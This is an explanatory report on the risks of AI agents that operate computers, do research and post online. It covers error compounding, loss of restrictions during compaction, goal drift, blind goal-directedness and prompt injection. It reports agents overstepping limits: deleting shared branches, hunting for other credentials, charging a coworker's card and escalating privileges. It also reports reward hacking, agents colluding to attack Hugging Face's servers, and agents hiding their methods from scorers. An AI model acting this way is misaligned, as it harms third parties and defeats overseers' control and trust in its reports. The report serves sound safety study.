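# Risks of AI agents that operate computers, do scientific research and act on social platforms

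## What an AI agent is and how it differs from a chatbot

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a goal and a set of tools, choosing each action itself until it judges the task done. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot answers a person's message and then does nothing until the person writes again. In an agent, software carries out some of what the model writes, for instance by running a command, clicking a button or publishing a post, and then gives the model the result.

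Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American in *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* that the field had for decades viewed every AI system as an agent, some of them very simple. The label spread further when companies began to market agents in late 2024. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found it applied to everything from programs that give a single reply to customer-service systems that work through many steps. The narrower sense, a model that runs in a loop and uses tools, is the one that matters for risk. People now use such agents to operate computers, carry out scientific research, and post and send messages on social platforms.

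### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a window seat on a Friday flight to Lisbon for under 300 euros. The agent would carry out the task in a loop, which OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an account of how the company's coding agent works.

The scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model, starts by assembling a prompt, one long text that contains the user's request, standing instructions, a few facts about the surroundings and a description of each tool. Each description gives the tool's name, what it does and the inputs it needs, such as two cities and a date for a flight search. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model. The model's reply either is a final message to the user or contains a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to do something.

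Here the model writes a short plan (search, compare, pay, report back) and requests a search. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The results show that the cheapest flight is full, so the model revises the plan, requests a search of another airline, finds a seat for 280 euros and requests the payment. The scaffold submits the form and passes back the confirmation. The model then writes "I have booked your flight" and requests nothing further, so the loop stops.

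The model only writes text, and the scaffold acts on that text by using the airline's website. This makes the scaffold the obvious place to check an action before it happens. In Bolin's description, the turn ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message for the user, but the loop itself does not check whether the booking is for the right Friday.

An agent like this plans mostly by writing more text. Codex gives the model a tool for recording a task plan and updating it as results come in, but the next step does not have to follow the plan. The agent's tools determine what it can do. A flight search tool can only search for flights, whereas the shell tool in Codex runs commands on the user's computer, which gives the agent access to most of what the machine can do. Codex confines the shell to a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching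 anything outside it. The sandbox does not cover tools that the user connects from elsewhere, and Bolin notes that these have to enforce their own limits.

Codex treats each call to the model as a fresh start and resends the entire history every time. That history has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction. The shorter version has to preserve any condition the user set at the beginning, such as the 300-euro limit. Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* that a false entry in such notes can affect later, unrelated tasks.

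An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that does the work and reports back. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its own coding agent, Anthropic notes that the subagent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally appear. If the first agent decides by itself to book business class and passes the booking to a subagent, the instruction looks to the subagent like it came from the user.

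### What changes from chat

If a chatbot gets a flight time wrong, the traveller has a chance to notice before paying. An agent that books flights can make the same mistake and buy the wrong ticket before the traveller notices. Su and colleagues write that a language model on its own has only "textual impact" and no resources beyond the computation that produces its answer, while an agent can change its surroundings directly and may control data, computing power and money.

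A person using a chatbot reads the output and then decides what to do about it, while a person using an agent often learns what it did from its closing message, after it has finished acting. Developers can make the scaffold ask permission before risky steps, but Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of these prompts and that people pay less attention as they see more of them.

An agent also reads a great deal that its user did not write. For the Lisbon errand, it reads search results and the pages of two airlines, and an agent with access to email reads whatever anyone sends. Any of this text may contain instructions that the agent follows as if they came from the user, which is known as prompt injection. The agent also needs the traveller's login and card details to book the flight. Mitchell and colleagues observe that an agent working through ordinary screens has the same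 level of control as the user, so it can delete files, impersonate the user on social media or spend money from a stored card without setting off any warning system.

These changes weaken the main safeguard of chatbots, which is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusal works when the harm is visible in the request, such as a request for help making a weapon, but an agent can also do harm while carrying out an ordinary request. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of incidents, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some stored only on one programmer's machine and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. In another case, a user typed "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared cluster of computers.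 The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

No sensible policy would have refused either request, since programmers routinely ask for such things, including deleting branches. The danger came from facts missing from the request, such as who else depended on those branches. A model could therefore refuse every harmful request and still delete branches that other people need.

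The same gap appears in safety testing. *Safactory* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025), which describes the laboratory's system for training and testing agents, argues that most existing evaluations ask a model single questions. Such tests can show whether the model will say something wrong, but they are a poor guide to whether an agent will do something wrong during a long task, where the outcome depends on the tools, the state of the environment and everything the agent did earlier. The laboratory has an interest in promoting its own system, but the branch-deletion case supports this argument, because a test consisting of the request alone would have found nothing wrong.

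### Four causes of a harmful action

The same damage can have quite different causes, and how it could have been prevented depends on the cause. Anthropic's post sorts dangerous actions by cause, and three of its categories apply to agents in general.

In an honest mistake, the agent causes harm because it misunderstands the situation, and better information would have prevented it. Anthropic's examples are an agent that thinks a shared resource is a test copy, or that someone else's branch is its own. In the Lisbon errand, the agent might make a non-refundable purchase, thinking it was only placing a provisional hold.

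Overeagerness is harder to spot. An overeager agent understands what the user wants and tries to deliver it, but goes further than the user would approve. One agent in Anthropic's log hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Similarly, if the user's personal card fails, an agent booking a flight might find a company card in the user's files and charge the flight to that. Anthropic calls this behaviour tricky to catch because each step looks like ordinary problem-solving.

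In a successful prompt injection, an outsider redirects the agent by planting instructions in a web page, a file or the output of a tool. For example, a page of flight offers could contain an instruction to send the traveller's passport number to a stranger.

Anthropic's fourth category is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. The company did not see this in practice when it wrote the post. A list of causes for agents in general needs a different fourth entry, misuse by the user, where the agent does what the user asked and the problem is the request itself. Mitchell and colleagues describe people using agents to run automated attacks at scale, or to tailor false information to current fears and spread it across several platforms. Refusal directly addresses only this cause of the four, because the harm may be visible in the request.

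Real incidents do not always fit a single category. Anthropic attributes the deleted branches to an overeager model and, in the same passage, to a "misinterpreted instruction", which sounds like an honest mistake. The agent probably did some of each, first misreading the scope of the request and then taking a drastic step without checking.

### Degrees of autonomy

Being an agent is a matter of degree, and researchers have proposed several scales. Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, distinguish five levels according to how much control the model has over the program's steps.

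| Level | What the model controls | The flight errand |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing; the program only displays its text | The model describes the options and the user books |
| Router | Which ready-made path the program follows | The model sorts the request under "new booking", and fixed software does the rest |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what details | The model fills in one flight search, and the program runs it |
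| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and whether to continue | The loop described above |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which the model writes and runs | Lacking a tool for one airline, the model writes a program to book there and runs it |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows with the control a user gives up. At the lowest level of their scale, an error only puts wrong text on a screen. At higher levels, it can make the system choose the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent it carries into later steps. Through the first four levels, developers decide what code the system can access, so they can block actions such as contacting third parties. At the fifth, the model can write code that creates a vulnerability no developer foresaw. They conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, and that systems which leave people some control offer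 a better balance of benefit and risk.

The paper's argument is about what greater control makes possible. It reviews research, product marketing and news coverage, and considers the effects on each of several values, including accuracy, privacy and trust. It does not compare accident rates between levels, so the scale can't be used to work out how much risk a given step up adds.

Greater autonomy can also bring greater benefits. An agent that needs approval for every flight search saves a traveller little work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that more autonomy can bring more assistance, greater efficiency and more relevant results, and that when a system is accurate, giving it more control makes it more useful. Some advocates of artificial general intelligence expect highly autonomous systems to help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues respond that such systems,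 if anyone builds them, should still leave people some control, and that they found no clear benefit in removing that remaining control.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about the top of the scale, which the paper defines inconsistently. Its table places any model that creates and executes new code at the fifth level, but its text reserves that level for systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". Codex and Claude Code routinely write and run code, so under the table's definition they already belong to the class that the paper says nobody should develop. A sandbox or a permission rule would take them out of that class under the text's definition.

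The second reading is easier to defend, and it implies that the level of autonomy depends on the particular deployment as much as on the model. Claude Code, for example, asks by default before it runs a command, but one setting turns off all of these requests without changing the model. Su and colleagues offer another five-level scale, on which the highest level requires an agent to be aligned with human values as well as independent. This combines good conduct with autonomy, and it is better to consider them separately when thinking about risk.

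### Three settings, and how long agents work unaided

A computer-use agent works through a computer's screen, browser, files or command line as a person would. In October 2024, Anthropic released an early version for public testing, which let its model Claude move a cursor and click buttons after receiving screenshots of a user's desktop. Codex CLI, a current example, works through the command line. It runs on the user's own machine, where it reads and edits files and executes commands.

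A research agent carries out several stages of scientific work, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments and writing up results. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that people can assign clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's staff still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

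A social-platform agent uses an account to read, post, reply or send messages where people or other agents can see its activity. Mitchell and colleagues cite a marketing product from the software company HubSpot, an agent that creates social media posts. Such a system fully meets this definition once it also publishes the posts and answers replies. The people it affects then include many who never chose to use it.

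The best-known measure of how much AI agents can do without help is the time horizon, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that duration. The agent's time horizon is the duration at which this chance falls to 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, and METR warns against reading it as the length of time an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

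Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), gave the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in March as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide means the test has few tasks left that are hard enough for the model. Since May, METR has marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

Company records show more directly how much work agents can do unaided. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI reported in November that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Performance varied widely by type of work, and the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Citing earlier OpenAI figures, eWeek reported in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that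 would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) described those hours as the agents' own working time, a confusion METR warns about.

The length of job that agents can complete also depends on the success rate required. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compared company records with extrapolations from METR's benchmark at a success rate of 80%. One extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which was therefore about twelve minutes. This can be consistent with the 46%, because agents may well finish nearly half of the jobs that last a few hours but reach 80% only on jobs that last minutes. Naam's comparison is open to dispute. One objection he discusses is that some tasks in the company data may have been impossible, which would lower the measured success rate.

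## How errors build up over many steps

Agents can sometimes finish jobs that they can't finish reliably, largely because small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a task succeeds only if every step does, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right completes it about 90% of the time.

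The formula also gives the longest task an agent can manage at a success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps for the 99% agent and 693 for the 99.9% agent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude that tests of short tasks understate progress, because a gain of less than one percentage point per step can make the longest feasible task ten times longer. If unfamiliar software lowers an agent's success rate per step from 99.9% to 99%, the longest task it can manage falls from 693 steps to 69.

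The formula assumes that any error ruins the task, but an agent can often read an error message and try again. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, so it performs like an agent with 99.9% accuracy. This requires the agent to notice the error and the error to be repairable. The results in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) are consistent with this. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as rebuilding an existing program, but did much worse on work that called for strategic judgment.

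Asking a model to check its own work is less dependable. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and told them to recheck it each time. Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text used up their context windows, so their accuracy collapsed sooner. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

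### From steps to hours

Steps are hard to count in real work, since one step might be a mouse click or a whole program. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) instead measures a task by the time a person would need for it. The model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet made a fatal error is equally likely to make one in each further minute of human work. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), so doubling the length squares the chance of success.

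Setting this expression equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.32T, and setting it equal to 0.99 gives t = 0.0145T. Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, would therefore be 80% reliable on tasks of up to almost four hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

The model fitted METR's early 2025 data reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks. From that, the model predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, and the measured figure was 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

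In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to the formula and makes it 0.5^((t/T)^k). A k of 1 gives the constant hazard again, and a k below 1 means that the risk per minute falls as the task gets longer. Every agent came out below 1, mostly near 0.6, and people came out at about 0.37. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the change matters most where users need high reliability:

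| Success rate required | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but its estimate of the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, is about twenty times higher. Ord called such figures "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. METR also has little data on long tasks. According to METR (2026), the current test suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those.

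### Why errors are not independent

The hazard can appear to fall with task length even if agents do not become safer as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of thirty minutes, and that the hazard is constant within every task. The agent succeeds on 59% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, it would succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks (59% squared). The true average is 47%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from easy tasks, so the hazard appears to fall. Zhao (2026) proved more generally, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that no Weibull curve or curve of METR's type, however precisely measured, can rule out a risk that rises within each task.

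An agent's success rate varies widely between tasks. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were an independent coin toss, the agent would succeed all six times on only one task in 64. Trying again therefore helps less than the simple formula suggests, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason.

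Zhao gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, chains of 24 short calculations in which each result feeds the next, then gave it the same chains with 24 more calculations added at the end. In the short version, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right. In the long version, only 573 did, although those steps were identical. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got its first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps. So p depends on the length of the task. Longer lists of numbers in the input accounted for the largest part of the drop in both models, even though they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for Qwen3-8B.

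These experiments tested small models on arithmetic, and it is unclear how far the result applies to agents, but they do suggest a remedy. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, errors fell back to the level of a short task. In practice, someone has to make sure the intermediate value is correct.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that when agents made business decisions over long runs, their average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and they rarely recovered after an error. Later steps may also have been harder, and the averages don't rule this out.

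Some breakdowns are more sudden. In Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, capable models make a profit in most runs. But every model has some runs in which it gets stuck in a loop and rarely recovers, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks. An average success rate hides these failures because a typical run looks fine.

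### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An early error can persist in the agent's own records. If an agent booking a flight to Lisbon notes down the wrong Friday, it can do every later step correctly and still buy a useless ticket. Compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, makes such an error harder to find. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that the summary becomes the agent's only record of the steps it covers, and that the next summary is built from it. The agent therefore treats everything in the summary as fact, including events that never happened. The paper proposes a checker that can delete entries from a summary but cannot add or rewrite any.

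Models may also make new mistakes because their input contains old ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this with their running-total task. Each model had a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. At every turn it received one word, looked up the number and added it to the total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, answering without written reasoning, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs.

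The researchers then replaced each model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many of these were wrong. At turn 100, they counted an answer as correct if the model had added properly to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a history without errors, but they also got worse after a history full of them. This is probably because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with errors.

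The Qwen3 reasoning models did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. An agent doing a real job can seldom ignore its earlier steps like this, because it needs to know which files it has changed or which messages it has sent. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one reply. Without it, even the largest models could not reliably add more than six numbers, whereas GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

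Sinha and colleagues also examined labelled failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that errors arising from earlier errors contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world). They acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks.

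### Restrictions lost in long runs

A summary can also leave out something true that the agent still needs. Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This approach had worked on a small test inbox. In a post quoted by Simon Willison, Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent then tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

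Experiments suggest that this was more than bad luck. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents started long tasks with three rules. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real sessions between programmers and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. The agent can reread a half-built program from the disk, but a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. An agent can therefore keep making good progress and score well after losing a rule that its work must follow to be acceptable.

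Avoiding compaction is not a good alternative. *Slipstream* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy dropped by 13.9% to 85% as the text grew longer, even though it still contained all the relevant information. For this reason, many systems compact the history well before the context window is full. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes pinning, which exempts a restriction from summarising so that it is still in the context when the agent decides what to do. Pinning cannot guarantee that the agent obeys, though. The paper also cites research in which models broke prohibitions more often as conversations grew longer, even when nothing had been deleted.

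### Drift away from the goal

An agent may gradually stop following its original goal even though it can still read that goal, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the instructions set low carbon emissions as the fund's real goal but told the agent to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. Once it did, the agent had to notice, invest for low emissions and sell the fund's high-emission shares. The researchers ran each version with 20 random variations and scored drift from 0 to 1. For example, an agent scored 0.2 if it put 60% of its available money into the right shares when an undisturbed agent put in 80%.

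Agents drifted more the longer they had spent pursuing profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64. Agents drifted more often by keeping shares they should have sold than by buying new ones of the wrong kind.

To find the cause of the drift, the researchers first replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction could not explain much of it. They also replaced the agent's earlier replies with random sentences, and agents became more likely to continue that pattern as the examples accumulated. Copying past behaviour is so far the better explanation, although most of the correlations supporting it were not statistically significant.

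Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This time the goal was profit, and the agents received messages within the simulation urging them to care about emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift.

The result changed when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and others identified the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder test that combined a takeover with a change of goal after 32 rounds. Unclear instructions caused part of the failure, since GPT-5 mini did much better when the prompt stated that existing shares counted too. All of these models date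 from 2025 or earlier, and the setting is artificial. Still, handing unfinished work from a cheaper model to a stronger one is an ordinary way to use agents, and a test that starts every model with a clean history would not reveal this weakness.

### Failing a task and doing damage

The formulas so far give the chance that an agent finishes its task, not the chance that it does harm. An agent that gives up halfway through a flight search has failed harmlessly, but *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found runs that counted as solved even though the agent had taken destructive, irreversible actions. Such behaviour may even partly explain higher success rates, since METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits to finish.

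Harm depends on the total number of actions across all tasks and users. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action among 10,000 is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. A company whose agents carry out 100 tasks a day, with 100 actions in each, should expect one harmful action a day on average, even though 99% of its tasks involve none. If a better model cuts the rate to a tenth and the company gives its agents ten times as much work, the expected number of harmful actions stays the same.

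Treating harmful actions as independent is a simplification here too. Suppose they come in bursts of ten, because an agent that has lost track of a restriction keeps violating it. At the same average rate, the chance of any harm on a given day falls from 63% to about 10%, but each day with harm has at least ten harmful actions. How much this clustering matters depends on whether anyone can undo the actions and how quickly someone notices the first one.

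Low rates of harmful actions are also hard to detect before release. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a test of 1,000 actions would contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires roughly 30,000 test actions with no harmful ones, and the result applies only to work that resembles the test.

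## How agents pursue a goal by means nobody intended

Unintended goal pursuit means working towards a stated goal, or a stand-in for it, in ways that the person who set the goal did not want. An agent can cause harm this way without first making an error. The agents that overstepped their limits on METR's harder tasks, for example, were working towards the goal in their instructions, but by means that nobody had approved.

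An agent may pursue a goal by unintended means when the request omits a constraint, the intended method fails, and training has rewarded the agent for persisting until the task is finished. For example, a traveller who asks for a flight to Lisbon under 300 euros does not tell the agent not to pay with someone else's card, because a human assistant would not need to be told. If the traveller's card is declined, the agent might charge the flight to a company card. That would meet every condition in the request, but the traveller would have forbidden it.

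During training, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had to buy a ticket in a simulated environment. It saw no card of its own but had access to a coworker's. In reasoning that Anthropic published, the model noted that using the card could be financial misuse, then used it anyway because it was in a sandbox. This is a case of overreach, which means knowingly acting beyond the scope or permission given for the task. Better information would not have helped, since the model had already identified the possible misuse.

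### How training rewards the wrong route

Much of agents' persistence comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Training then makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The score is a stand-in for what the developers want, and a program that checks only the end result gives a successful trick the same score as an honest solution. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training or testing without doing the task that the score should measure. Research agents can game an experiment's metrics in the same way.

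In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs with its own. It found a flaw in this setup that let it access the original, and it copied the original into its submission. The copy earned a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

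Impossible tasks make the problem much worse. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in 60% of its attempts and cheats successfully in 2%. One in 31 rewarded attempts then reinforces cheating. If the task has no honest solution and the agent still cheats successfully in 2% of its attempts, every rewarded attempt reinforces cheating.

Broken tasks get into training by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files, in an environment that blocked the internet. After reasoning about the task for a long time, the agent tried and failed to break into an internal server to reach the internet.

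Another agent succeeded at a task that required it to publish a post on a simulated social media site with an "updated" time of exactly noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to give itself the same rights and changed the time outside the interface. The post then met the requirement, and the agent received its reward.

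OpenAI later searched the written reasoning of its models for similar cases. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and this kind of probing also increased in one of them. Most of the cheating was mild, such as looking up an answer on a public website. OpenAI points out that a hidden shortcut is sometimes what a user wants, which makes it hard to distinguish acceptable shortcuts from cheating in training.

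### Blind goal-directedness in ordinary tasks

In everyday computer work, agents also pursue goals they should question. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Microsoft researchers, calls this blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue what the user asked for regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability or context. The researchers built 90 tasks on a simulated desktop, 30 for each of three patterns of this behavior, and gave nine models up to 15 steps per task. Another model judged whether the agent set out to do the wrong thing in each run and whether it succeeded. Its verdicts agreed with human annotators' 93.75% of the time.

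| Pattern | Example | Set out to do it | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring context | Copy the text of a file into a comment on someone's post, when the text is a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when a request is ambiguous | Run "a script" that tidies a folder, when there are two and the wrong one deletes every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Accepting a contradictory or impossible goal | Protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |

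The averages across all tasks were 80.8% and 41.3%. The third pattern has the lowest completion rate because nearly half of its tasks are impossible, but agents could still do damage while trying to complete them. When the researchers asked for a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk too small for it, agents failed in the graphical interface and then tried sensitive disk commands, which sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start.

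A low completion rate can also reflect a lack of ability. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, set out to do the wrong thing in more than 84% of tasks but completed it in only about a fifth. A more capable model with the same tendency would do far more harm. Claude Opus 4 set out to do the wrong thing least often, in 63.3% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 95.5%.

Instructions helped a little. Telling agents to consider safety, feasibility and context lowered the average from 80.8% to 65.2%, and telling them to pause and reflect before acting lowered it to 61.4%.

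These figures don't measure how often agents misbehave in normal use. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through pilot runs until the tasks reliably provoked the behaviour, and gave the judge hints about what to look for in each. The first measure also counts fairly harmless persistence, such as scrolling endlessly through YouTube for a video uploaded 46 years ago. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. But the tasks did not require an attacker, and in many of them the user meant no harm, as in the accidental deletions people report from everyday use.

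Many of these agents apparently never noticed the problem, so most of this behavior is not overreach. The study also describes runs in which an agent's actions did not match its reasoning, and others in which the agent's only justification for a harmful step was that the user had asked for it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, impossible tasks and trained persistence led OpenAI's agents to attack another company. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack software. It had trained the research model to be highly persistent. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and has to produce a working attack that uses it. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. It ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart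 from one another.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of these probably have no solution, because it is hard to establish in advance whether anyone can exploit a particular flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they were 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

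Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, only about 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

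Participation also rose with reasoning effort, which is roughly how much reasoning text OpenAI allowed an agent to write. Extra reasoning may make an agent more willing to break rules, or a longer run may give it more steps at which to try a forbidden route. OpenAI's figures do not separate these explanations. Either way, a developer who gives agents more time on an impossible task should expect more of them to break rules.

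OpenAI and METR both describe reward hacking, but they disagree somewhat about the motive. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, to get a passing score on tasks they already considered impossible. METR's explanation fits the 93% figure better, since an agent that is sure its task has no solution gains little from searching for one.

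METR found from the agents' reasoning that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. Some also worked on disguising how they had obtained their answers, mainly to fool the automated scorer.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI could have stopped the activity earlier. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the internal server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

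An experiment at Anthropic supports the link between reward hacking and attacks of this kind. The company built a simplified simulation of the incident and made the break-ins easy, so that it tested an agent's willingness more than its skill. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%). This is one model in one scenario, but the difference from zero is large.

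### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real systems in three incidents, and in September it reported a fourth. It searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for other incidents and found none of similar severity.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve secret text, the flag. The models had internet access because someone had misconfigured the environment, although the prompts stated that they had none. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

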